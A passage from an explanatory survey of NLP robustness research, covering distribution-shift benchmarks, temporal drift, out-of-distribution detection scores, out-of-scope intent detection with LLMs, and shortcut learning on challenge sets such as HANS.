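On the new datasets, models lost an average of 20% of their in-distribution score. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, while people scored 80.1. Yang and colleagues concluded that models which beat people on GLUE still did much worse than people on unfamiliar text. But nearly half of people's 5.5-point lead comes from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where they scored 59.0 and ELECTRA-large scored 37.9. ELECTRA-large did better than people on sentiment, 94.7 to 92.4. The human scores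 for three of the tasks were provisional.

Yang and colleagues found that OOD scores rose in line with in-distribution scores on most tasks. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa Base for NLI, training only the output layer made it less accurate on both in-distribution and OOD text. Training that layer first and then the whole network worked slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

GLUE-X uses datasets chosen mainly because their labels matched. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that BOSS, Yuan and colleagues' benchmark of deliberately difficult shifts, covers five tasks, each with one large training dataset and three OOD datasets. For toxicity, models train on ordinary online comments, and one of the three OOD datasets is AdvCivil, which *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) describes as an adversarial version of the same comments. BOSS therefore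 combines changes of source with text meant to mislead a model, and a developer can't tell from a low average which of the two lowered the score.

Yuan and colleagues tried five methods for making fine-tuned models more robust and found no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. This agrees with what Awadalla and colleagues found for RXF and FreeLB. But *SAFT* (2024), a later method that updates only a small share of a model's parameters, reports higher OOD scores than ordinary fine-tuning on all five BOSS tasks.

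### Text from later years

Every deployed model eventually has to process text written after its training data. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how this affects models that predict the next word. It compared a model trained on text up to September 2017 with one trained on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. It tested both on other articles from those two years using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

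The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher on one collection of news, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The difference was larger for more recent articles. The model had the most trouble with names, numbers and words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. A model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity overall but went out of date at the same rate.

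The strongest recent study, by Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, repeats this with many more years of text. They trained a separate model on each year of three large web collections, the longest running from 2013 to 2025, and calculated

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on year s. Like the target drop, this allows for some years being harder to predict than others. Excess loss grew steadily with the distance between the two years, and it was greater when a model trained on the past had to predict the future than the other way round. Some of the change comes from how the text was collected, since the web crawl behind all three collections expanded its coverage in 2017.

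Higher prediction error does not always mean worse answers. When Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held certain government posts in 2019, models whose training data ended earlier were substantially less accurate. But when questions came with a news article containing the answer, a model could copy what it needed from the article, and one whose training text ended in 2008 scored the same on 2009 articles as one trained through 2009 (0.47 F1).

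Newer models also have trouble when they must rely on memory. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models spot false citations, the false-positive rates of GPT-5.1 and three other models rose by 35 to 62 percentage points on papers from 2024 and 2025. The form of the question also matters. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on scientific papers published over 26 months. Scores on fill-in-the-blank questions fell for papers published after the models' training data ended, but scores on questions that a language model had written from the same papers did not.

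Thomas and colleagues found no single direction of change on benchmarks either. They tested two 2026 versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both did worse on later papers when matching citations to the right source, but better on later articles when answering questions about the news. Those articles date from 2007 to 2020, so the improvement is only weak evidence of how the models handle events after their training. Unlike excess loss, these scores also aren't adjusted for questions being harder in some years.

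Scores change enough from year to year to affect which model a developer should choose. Across 19 open models and model settings and 12 dated datasets, the average of all past scores differed from the next year's score by 3.1 points, while the latest year's score differed from it by 2.0. The worst case was sorting scientific papers by subject. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average past score for all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to predict, but Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode on, performed best in ten of them.

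## Can a classifier tell when a text does not belong?

OOD detection is meant to flag texts that do not belong before anyone acts on the classifier's label. Pretrained transformers did this much better than most older models when the unfamiliar texts came from an unrelated dataset. They did worse when the texts resembled the training data but fit none of the known labels, which is the more common problem in deployed systems.

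### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives each text an anomaly score, which should be higher for unfamiliar texts. The developer sets a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. Researchers test the detector on in-distribution and OOD texts, counting the OOD texts it misses and the in-distribution texts it wrongly flags.

The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the classifier gives its top label:

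MSP(x) = max_y p(y | x)

If a classifier rates a review 97% positive and 3% negative, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.97. The anomaly score is the negative of the MSP, so the least confident predictions get the highest scores. With two labels, the MSP cannot fall below 0.5.

As an invented example, suppose that a sentiment classifier receives 20 film reviews like those it trained on and 20 newsgroup posts.

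| MSP | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

FAR95 is the share of in-distribution texts that the system wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD texts. To catch 19 of the 20 posts, the system must flag every text with an MSP of 0.90 or less. That includes eight of the 20 reviews, so FAR95 is 40%. A detector that scored texts at random would have a FAR95 of 95%.

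AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD text gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution text. In the example, the post has the lower MSP in 12 × 19 + 7 × 15 = 333 of the 400 pairs of one post and one review, so AUROC is about 83%, compared with 50% for chance.

Many later papers report FPR95, which sounds like FAR95 but holds the other error rate fixed. FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution texts. In the example, accepting every text with an MSP of at least 0.85 lets in 19 of the 20 reviews and five of the 20 posts, so FPR95 is 25%. FAR95 for the same scores is 40%, so figures for the two measures are not comparable.

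### Film-review classifiers and five outside datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on short film reviews from SST-2, then compared their confidence on other SST-2 reviews with their confidence on five datasets not used in training. These contained newsgroup posts, image descriptions (Multi30K), English sentences from a translation dataset (WMT16), and joined sentence pairs from two NLI datasets (RTE and SNLI).

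| Model | Mean FAR95 (lower is better) | Mean AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| LSTM (word2vec) | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| Convolutional network (GloVe) | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 |

The LSTM was no better than chance on average. The bag of words had an AUROC of 17 on the newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about posts on subjects like motorcycles and space than about film reviews. The convolutional networks beat chance on every dataset, but every pretrained transformer did better on average. Hendrycks and colleagues had not expected accuracy alone to make the transformers better detectors, because more accurate image classifiers had not reliably been better at detection.

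RoBERTa had the best mean AUROC but a worse mean FAR95 than either version of BERT. Its FAR95 was 61 on the image descriptions and 65 on the translation sentences, compared with 23 and 44 for BERT Large. RoBERTa's AUROC on the same two datasets was 89 and 83. The two measures can disagree because FAR95 depends heavily on the OOD texts that are hardest to catch. If the model labels slightly more than 5% of the image descriptions very confidently, those descriptions get very low anomaly scores. Lowering the threshold enough to catch some of them makes the system flag many ordinary reviews too. Those few descriptions hardly affect AUROC, which averages over all pairs. FAR95 is therefore the better guide for a system that must catch nearly all OOD texts.

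Even BERT Large would have flagged nearly a third of ordinary film reviews to catch 95% of the out-of-distribution texts. Hendrycks and colleagues called detection with pretrained transformers "far from perfect".

### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, objected to tests that pair arbitrary datasets. People usually know what a system is for, so they rarely send a film-review classifier an NLI example. Arora and colleagues asked instead what changes when a text is unfamiliar. They divided its features into two groups:

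- Semantic features, s, help determine the label. In a review, "best" and "beautifully" are examples.
- Background features, b, have nothing to do with the label. Words such as "movie" or "book" show what the review is about, but not whether it is favourable.

A background shift mainly changes the background features, b, as when a classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews. A semantic shift mainly changes the semantic features, s, typically because a new class has appeared. Arora and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers.

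The division explains why a classifier's confidence can miss a background shift. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ_y′ p(x | y′) p(y′).

Background features do not depend on the label. If they are also independent of the semantic features, then p(x | y) = p(b) p(s | y). The factor p(b) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

p(y | x) = p(s | y) p(y) / Σ_y′ p(s | y′) p(y′).

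If restaurant vocabulary makes a review a thousand times less probable under the training distribution, the top and bottom of the fraction both shrink a thousandfold, so the classifier's confidence stays the same. But the probability of the text, p(x) = p(s) p(b), falls by the same factor, so a detector that estimates p(x) should flag the review.

Arora and colleagues estimated p(x) with GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, after fine-tuning it on the in-distribution text. Their anomaly score was perplexity:

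PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ],

where T is the number of tokens. Dividing by T matters because a long text has a low total probability however ordinary it is. When Arora and colleagues used the total probability to pick out SST-2's short reviews from IMDb's long ones, AUROC was close to 0.

For the confidence score, they fine-tuned RoBERTa Base on the same text.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity |
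|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDb film reviews | Background | 66.2 | 97.9 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 75.6 | 96.7 |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia entry | Ten other classes | Semantic | 88.8 | 75.4 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs of sentiment or NLI datasets, and confidence did better on both sets of unseen classes. The evidence for semantic shift is weaker because it comes from only two datasets, and perplexity did better on the Wikipedia entries when measured by FAR95. The cancellation described above is also idealised. A real classifier may learn some background features it does not need, as Arora and colleagues suspected when a larger RoBERTa was much better at telling Yelp reviews from IMDb ones.

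### When a classifier generalises too well to notice

The classifier trained on SST-2 was poor at detecting Yelp reviews as out-of-distribution. But it labelled 94.4% of them correctly, slightly more than its 93.8% on SST-2, so high confidence on them was justified. A classifier that generalises well and whose confidence matches its accuracy will be confident on unfamiliar text, so its confidence is a poor way to detect such text.

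In Arora and colleagues' results, too, confidence was better at detecting out-of-distribution text where accuracy fell most than where it rose. They tested 12 pairs of sentiment or NLI datasets. In the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, the AUROC of confidence was at least 75.6. In the three where accuracy rose, the AUROC was at most 57.5. They also trained NLI classifiers on one MNLI genre and tested them on another. A classifier trained on articles from the magazine *Slate* was more accurate on government documents (87.8%) than on *Slate* itself (82.5%), and its confidence was worse than chance at telling the two apart, with an AUROC of 45.3.

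Whether this is a failure depends on whether the detector is meant to catch unfamiliar text or text the classifier handles poorly. If it is meant to prevent wrong answers, flagging the Yelp reviews would mostly discard right ones. Arora and colleagues suggested that developers facing mainly background shifts may do better to improve the classifier on the new text than to flag it. In medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, they favoured abstaining as the more cautious option. Developers cannot check accuracy on new text without labels, so a perplexity warning still has some use as a reason to collect them.

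A score that only measures unfamiliarity does not help an operator choose between these responses. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, different kinds of unfamiliar data can produce the same distribution of any single score. In their image experiments, detectors that easily separated familiar from unfamiliar data were much worse at identifying the kind of unfamiliar data. They tested images and tabular data, but the proof also applies to text.

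### Challenge sets defeat both scores

Arora and colleagues also tried both scores on challenge sets, which target a classifier's suspected weaknesses. A warning would be most useful on these texts, because the classifier is likely to get them wrong.

| Familiar text | Challenge set | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Reviews that people edited to reverse the sentiment | 63.7 | 53.5 |
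| MNLI | Template sentences with heavy word overlap (HANS) | 55.0 | 98.3 |
| MNLI | "And false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 60.5 | 44.5 |
| MNLI | "And true is true" added five times to the premise | 51.6 | 19.6 |
| MNLI | A word replaced by its opposite | 55.3 | 4.5 |

Confidence failed because these examples often contain the clues that the classifier learned to rely on. A model that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment will be confident about two sentences that share nearly all their words, whether or not one entails the other.

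Perplexity did very well on HANS, whose templates produce sentences unlike those in MNLI. On the last two sets it did far worse than chance, because GPT-2 usually assigned the challenge examples lower perplexity than ordinary MNLI text. Both sets are repetitive. In the last, the hypothesis copies the premise except for one word, so almost every word GPT-2 has to predict in the hypothesis has already appeared in the premise. Arora and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could use repetition to evade such a detector.

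Even a simple word-counting classifier could recognise the examples in the MNLI challenge sets when it was trained on labelled examples of both kinds of text. It scored at least 97 on each set. A detector in use has no such labelled examples to learn from. On the edited film reviews, the classifier scored only 77.5 even with labelled examples, probably because people had changed so few words.

### Measuring distance from the training texts

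Detectors can also look inside the network. RoBERTa represents each text x as an embedding h(x), a list of numbers, and similar texts tend to get similar embeddings. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested two scores that measure how far a new text lies from the training texts. With a minus sign, so that a low score means an unfamiliar text, they are:

Mahalanobis score: S(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

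Nearest-neighbour score: S(x) = −‖z − z_k‖

In the Mahalanobis score, μ_c is the average embedding of the training texts in class c, and the score uses the class whose average is closest. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations are related. The score uses the inverse of Σ, so differences count for less in directions where the training texts vary a lot. For example, if the directions are independent, a one-unit step adds 0.25 to the squared distance in a direction with variance 4 and 4 in a direction with variance 0.25. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It scales every embedding to length one and measures the distance from the new text, z, to its k-th closest training text, z_k.

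Earlier work had usually fine-tuned the model on the in-distribution text first. Uppaal and colleagues compared this with using pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning. The table gives FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score, so lower is better and chance is again 95%.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | After ordinary fine-tuning | Without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | 28.5% | 0.0% |
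| Newsgroup posts | IMDb film reviews | 20.6% | 1.2% |
| IMDb film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 61.8% | 0.4% |
| Some news categories | Other news categories | 46.7% | 93.9% |

Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa recognised text from another dataset almost perfectly but could hardly recognise unseen news categories. The nearest-neighbour score did slightly better on these categories, though its FPR95 was still 84.5%.

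Uppaal and colleagues explain the contrast by how the embeddings cluster. Pretraining places texts from the same source close together, whatever their class, so a text from another source stands out but a new category of news does not. Fine-tuning separates the classes, leaving gaps between them where texts from an unseen category can fall. Texts from other sources can also fall in these gaps, closer to the known classes than before.

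The model cannot classify texts without fine-tuning, so a developer who wants both to classify texts and to detect those that don't belong has to compromise or run two models. Uppaal and colleagues recommended stopping fine-tuning early. With one training method, AUROC for detecting the RTE pairs fell from 95.5 after one round of training on newsgroup posts to 91.9 after ten, while accuracy on the posts rose from about 81% to 86%. Training only the output layer, which leaves the embeddings unchanged, gave 61% accuracy after 100 rounds.

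Distance is still a better score than confidence if a system must keep its fine-tuned model. After ten rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup posts, FPR95 on the RTE pairs (lower is better) was 68.4% with MSP, the confidence score, and 28.5% with the Mahalanobis distance.

### Requests an assistant cannot handle

One of the perfect scores in the 2023 study came from telling newsgroup posts apart from short requests to a voice assistant. The requests came from CLINC150, a dataset built for a much harder problem. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to test assistants that recognise a fixed list of requests, called intents, such as transferring money or setting the language. Users do not know the list, so they inevitably ask for things that are not on it.

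CLINC150 contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and 1,200 out-of-scope requests that match none of them. Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so they are similar in style and often in subject. "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, while "create a contact labeled mom" is not. Some of the out-of-scope requests were failed attempts to write in-scope ones. Others came from prompts on outside topics. Only about 69% of the responses to these prompts were out of scope, so experts had to check them against the full list of intents.

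Larson and colleagues measured accuracy on in-scope requests and recall on out-of-scope ones, meaning the share of them that the system caught. They gave priority to recall because a missed out-of-scope request leads to a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only makes the user rephrase. They tried three methods with BERT:

- Setting a threshold on the classifier's confidence gave 96.2% accuracy and 52.3% recall.
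- Adding "out of scope" as a 151st label, with 100 training examples, gave 96.9% accuracy and 40.3% recall.
- Training a separate classifier to decide first whether a request was in scope gave 94.4% accuracy and 46.5% recall, even with 250 out-of-scope examples.

With 250 out-of-scope training examples, the 151st label reached 59.2% recall. Rasa, an open-source platform for building assistants, had the highest recall of any system (66.0%) but was less accurate on in-scope requests (90.9%). BERT recognised almost all in-scope requests but missed about half of the out-of-scope ones.

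A large language model needs no training examples to detect out-of-scope text. The developer lists the intents in the prompt and tells the model to answer "out of scope" if none fits. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes this method with three open models. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares it with fine-tuning on CLINC150, using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

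| | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5, no training |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope recall | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy on all requests | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Typical response time | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |

RoBERTa's recall was about the same as the 59.2% that BERT had reached seven years earlier, also with 250 out-of-scope training examples. The comparison between RoBERTa and Claude somewhat favors Claude, because Claude rejected requests more readily. The published scores imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 3.5% of in-scope requests and RoBERTa about 0.2%. Rodrigues and Vas tested each model at only one setting, so their results do not show how many more out-of-scope requests RoBERTa would have caught at Claude's false-alarm rate.

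Prompting also lets the list of intents change without retraining. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first app's list. It scored 96.8% on the first app and 0% on the second, because it could not output the new labels. Claude scored about 94% on each app when its prompt contained that app's list. Its instructions, rather than a set of training examples, determined what counted as out of scope.

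### Unfamiliar prompts to large models

It is harder to say what is out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the web. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, got around this by training a small version of GPT-2 only on simple stories without typos, so that any typo was certainly new to it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features became active than on clean text. Their anomaly score combines two signs of unfamiliarity, activity in rarely active features and activity the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta, the method also flagged successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

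Other researchers define unfamiliar text as text outside the model's assigned task. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, wanted to stop an AI agent with a narrow role from handling requests outside that role. They recorded which features were active in each layer of Google's Gemma 2 models and, using only in-scope text, learned which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer. A request that produces unusual sequences gets a high anomaly score.

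They compared this with a method from *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024), which divides the probability a fine-tuned model assigns to a text by the probability the same model assigned before fine-tuning. A high ratio means fine-tuning made the text more likely, which suggests the text is in scope. The ratio should also reduce the problem of repetition, since both models assign high probability to repeated words.

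The new method was competitive on several datasets where the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from the same source. On CLINC150, however, the smaller Gemma model's performance dropped sharply. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features that are too coarse for 150 narrow intents, so different requests activate much the same ones. The difficulty that Uppaal and colleagues found with news categories therefore persists in a newer and larger kind of model.

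Models that write text need a different kind of score, because they don't assign confidence to a short list of labels. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) cite a summariser trained on BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A common method is to average a text's token embeddings and measure the Mahalanobis distance from that average to those of familiar texts, but averaging can hide what is unusual about a text. Suppose familiar texts contain one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts contain one at (1, −1) and one at (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no distance between averages can tell the two kinds of text apart.

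Hofmann and colleagues replaced the plain average with several weighted averages that use learned token weights. For a model that summarises BBC articles, average FPR95 over four outside datasets fell from 27.84% with the best earlier method to 4.67%. The gain was greatest on news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the hardest of the four, where FPR95 fell from 74.20% to 12.88%. On English-to-French translation, it fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%, so the detector still accepted most of the unfamiliar text.

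A model can invent an answer to a familiar kind of question, and detecting unfamiliar prompts would not prevent this. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies out-of-distribution detection methods to this problem by treating each choice of the next token as a classification. It reports strong accuracy at detecting false answers in reasoning tasks. Earlier detectors had worked less well on these tasks than on simple questions.

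## Do models learn the task or a shortcut?

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right label for most of a dataset's examples without requiring the skill the dataset's makers wanted to test. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers wrote many examples on which suspected shortcuts fail, and the leading models usually failed on them too. Pretrained transformers did better than older models on some of these tests, largely because they learned more from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. When researchers removed those examples, most pretrained models did little better than guessing.

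### Judging entailment by shared words

The artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI are clues in the hypothesis alone. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that compare the two sentences. They suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and they described three versions of this rule, from the broadest to the narrowest:

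- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn these rules. The training data contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify those 133 correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation, without giving up the lexical overlap rule.

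McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs. For each rule, they wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, then used software to generate 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so a model cannot reject "The lawyer visited the doctors" as an unlikely event. They scored only entailment against non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in these sentences.

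| Rule | Example where the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

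BERT scored 84% on MNLI, but on HANS it predicted "entailment" for almost every example. Where the rules give the wrong answer, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. Three older models did worse than BERT on lexical overlap, scoring at most 2%. BERT's accuracy for that rule also varied widely by sentence type. It scored 39% on sentences with "and", such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 0% when the only change was to swap the subject and object.

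People found HANS harder than MNLI but did not make the same mistake as the models. McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of 200 crowd workers for missing easy control questions. The remaining 95 averaged 76%, and their accuracy was about the same whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

### Distracting sentences and stress tests

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced an earlier challenge set for reading comprehension. Each SQuAD passage in it ends with an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. To write this sentence, software swaps the question's names and numbers for similar ones and its adjectives for opposites, invents an answer of the same type as the true one, and combines the altered question and invented answer into a statement. Crowd workers then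 correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

In one passage, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a version of BiDAF answered correctly. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

The average F1 of sixteen models, all older than BERT, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst-case score, because the procedure tries up to five sentences on each model and keeps the most damaging one. With a single sentence chosen at random, the BiDAF ensemble's F1 fell from 80.0 to 46.9, compared with 34.2 in the worst case. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 on the random sentences.

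Jia and Liang tested reading comprehension models that treated a sentence about a different player and a different game as if it answered the question. They called this weakness overstability, the opposite of the oversensitivity that makes an image classifier change its answer because of invisible noise.

For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 mistakes by a leading NLI model and attributed 29 to misleading word overlap and 13 to words such as "not". They then automatically generated six large tests that target the kinds of errors they found. Arora and colleagues later used three of these tests to evaluate anomaly detectors. The scores below are for the model whose mistakes Naik and colleagues read. It scored 74.2% on ordinary MNLI examples; guessing would score 33%.

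| Stress test | How software makes the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replaces a word with its opposite, as in "I love" and "I hate the Cinderella story" | 15.1% |
| Numerical reasoning | Changes the numbers in sentences from algebra problems | 21.2% |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2% |
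| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.2% |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word | 51.1% |

The word overlap test has a confusing name because the words it adds make the two sentences less alike, whereas HANS makes them more alike. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that transformers reached only about 60% accuracy on this test but lost almost no accuracy on the length mismatch test. The paper suggests that the models pay more attention to the hypothesis, which the word overlap test changes, than to the premise.

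### A gap in the data or a weakness of the model?

A low score on a challenge set has at least two possible causes. The model may be unable to learn what the test requires, or its training data may not have required it to. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed distinguishing these causes by taking a model trained on the original dataset, fine-tuning it on a small number of challenge examples, and scoring it again on both the original and challenge test sets.

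| Result of the extra training | Likely explanation | Tests with this result |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score rises to near the original score, which holds steady | The original training data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model cannot adapt to the challenge | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their artifacts or the mix of labels | Numerical reasoning, distracting sentences |

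For word overlap and negation, 100 examples were enough for ESIM, an LSTM-based NLI model, to close more than 90% of the gap. That is less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, so the failure seems to come from a lack of such examples in the training data. The length mismatch result is less informative than it appears in the table, because ESIM had lost only 2.5% on that test.

ESIM closed the gap on the numerical reasoning test entirely after training on 100 examples, which is implausibly few for learning arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", that 95% of these are neutral, and that three simple rules score over 80%, so ESIM had probably learned a new shortcut. BiDAF closed about 60% of the gap on passages with distracting sentences after training on 400 examples, but the distractor always comes last, so the model could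 have learned to ignore the last sentence. A model could also pass the word overlap test by learning to ignore "and true is true". Inoculation is therefore good evidence that a model can adapt to a test, but weaker evidence that it has learned the skill.

Liu and colleagues tested only models from before BERT. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied their method to RoBERTa Large on a task where a model judges statements about a table. After training on 100 to 300 altered examples, the model did better on altered examples but worse on the original test sets.

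McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. To check whether it had only memorised templates, they repeated the training with some sentence types left out. BERT scored 84% on sentences such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not entail that the artists saw the authors, although the training data had no sentences with such adverbs. But it scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, probably because none of the passives in the added data did.

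"Right for the Wrong Reasons" also tested BERT on sentences comparing two things, taken from another dataset. Extra training on examples built from the HANS templates raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences where word overlap is misleading, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. BERT had learned something more general than the templates, though much less general than a perfect HANS score would suggest.

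### Learning from rare counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) included a transformer without pretraining, which Hendrycks and colleagues had not tested. Trained on MNLI from random weights, BERT Base scored 49.9% overall on HANS, about what a model would get by always answering "entailment". With pretraining, BERT Base scored 62.5%, BERT Large 71.4% and RoBERTa Large 77.1%.

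Tu and colleagues traced this advantage to a small part of the training data. They counted 727 non-entailment examples in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They then removed non-entailment examples from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models did about as badly on HANS as models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect. Pretraining had helped the models learn from rare examples, but had not taught them to reject the shortcut when those examples were missing.

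The advantage of pretraining disappeared on PAWS, a challenge set of question pairs that use the same words but have different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" After training on QQP, GLUE's set of duplicate questions, the pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, while BERT without pretraining scored 40.6%. QQP has only 247 such counterexamples, and models need more of them to learn PAWS than to learn HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on each challenge set, every model soon reached 100% on HANS, but the models struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are more complex and average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS.

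The length of fine-tuning also mattered. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Longer training accounts for much of the difference between the overall HANS accuracy of McCoy and colleagues' BERT, 53.8%, and that of Tu and colleagues', 62.5%. A developer who ends training when the in-distribution score stops improving would miss this gain.

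This conflicts with the advice for mislabelled data, where Tänzer and colleagues got good results by stopping training before BERT memorised the errors. Wrong labels and rare counterexamples both go against the pattern in most of the data, so a model probably learns both late. A model trained on a dataset with many errors may not be able to learn the counterexamples without also learning the mistakes.

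As a remedy, Tu and colleagues trained models on related datasets at the same time. This improved scores on the challenge sets without lowering in-distribution accuracy, mainly by helping the models learn from the rare examples.

### Contrast sets

A challenge set can only test a shortcut that someone has suspected. Gardner and colleagues wanted a test that stays close to an existing dataset and requires no theory of how a particular model fails. They represent every possible text as a point on a plane, where a winding line, the true decision boundary, separates the points by correct label. If data collectors leave some regions empty, a much simpler line may separate the remaining points. A test set drawn at random from the same data has the same empty regions, so a model that has learned the simpler line scores well.

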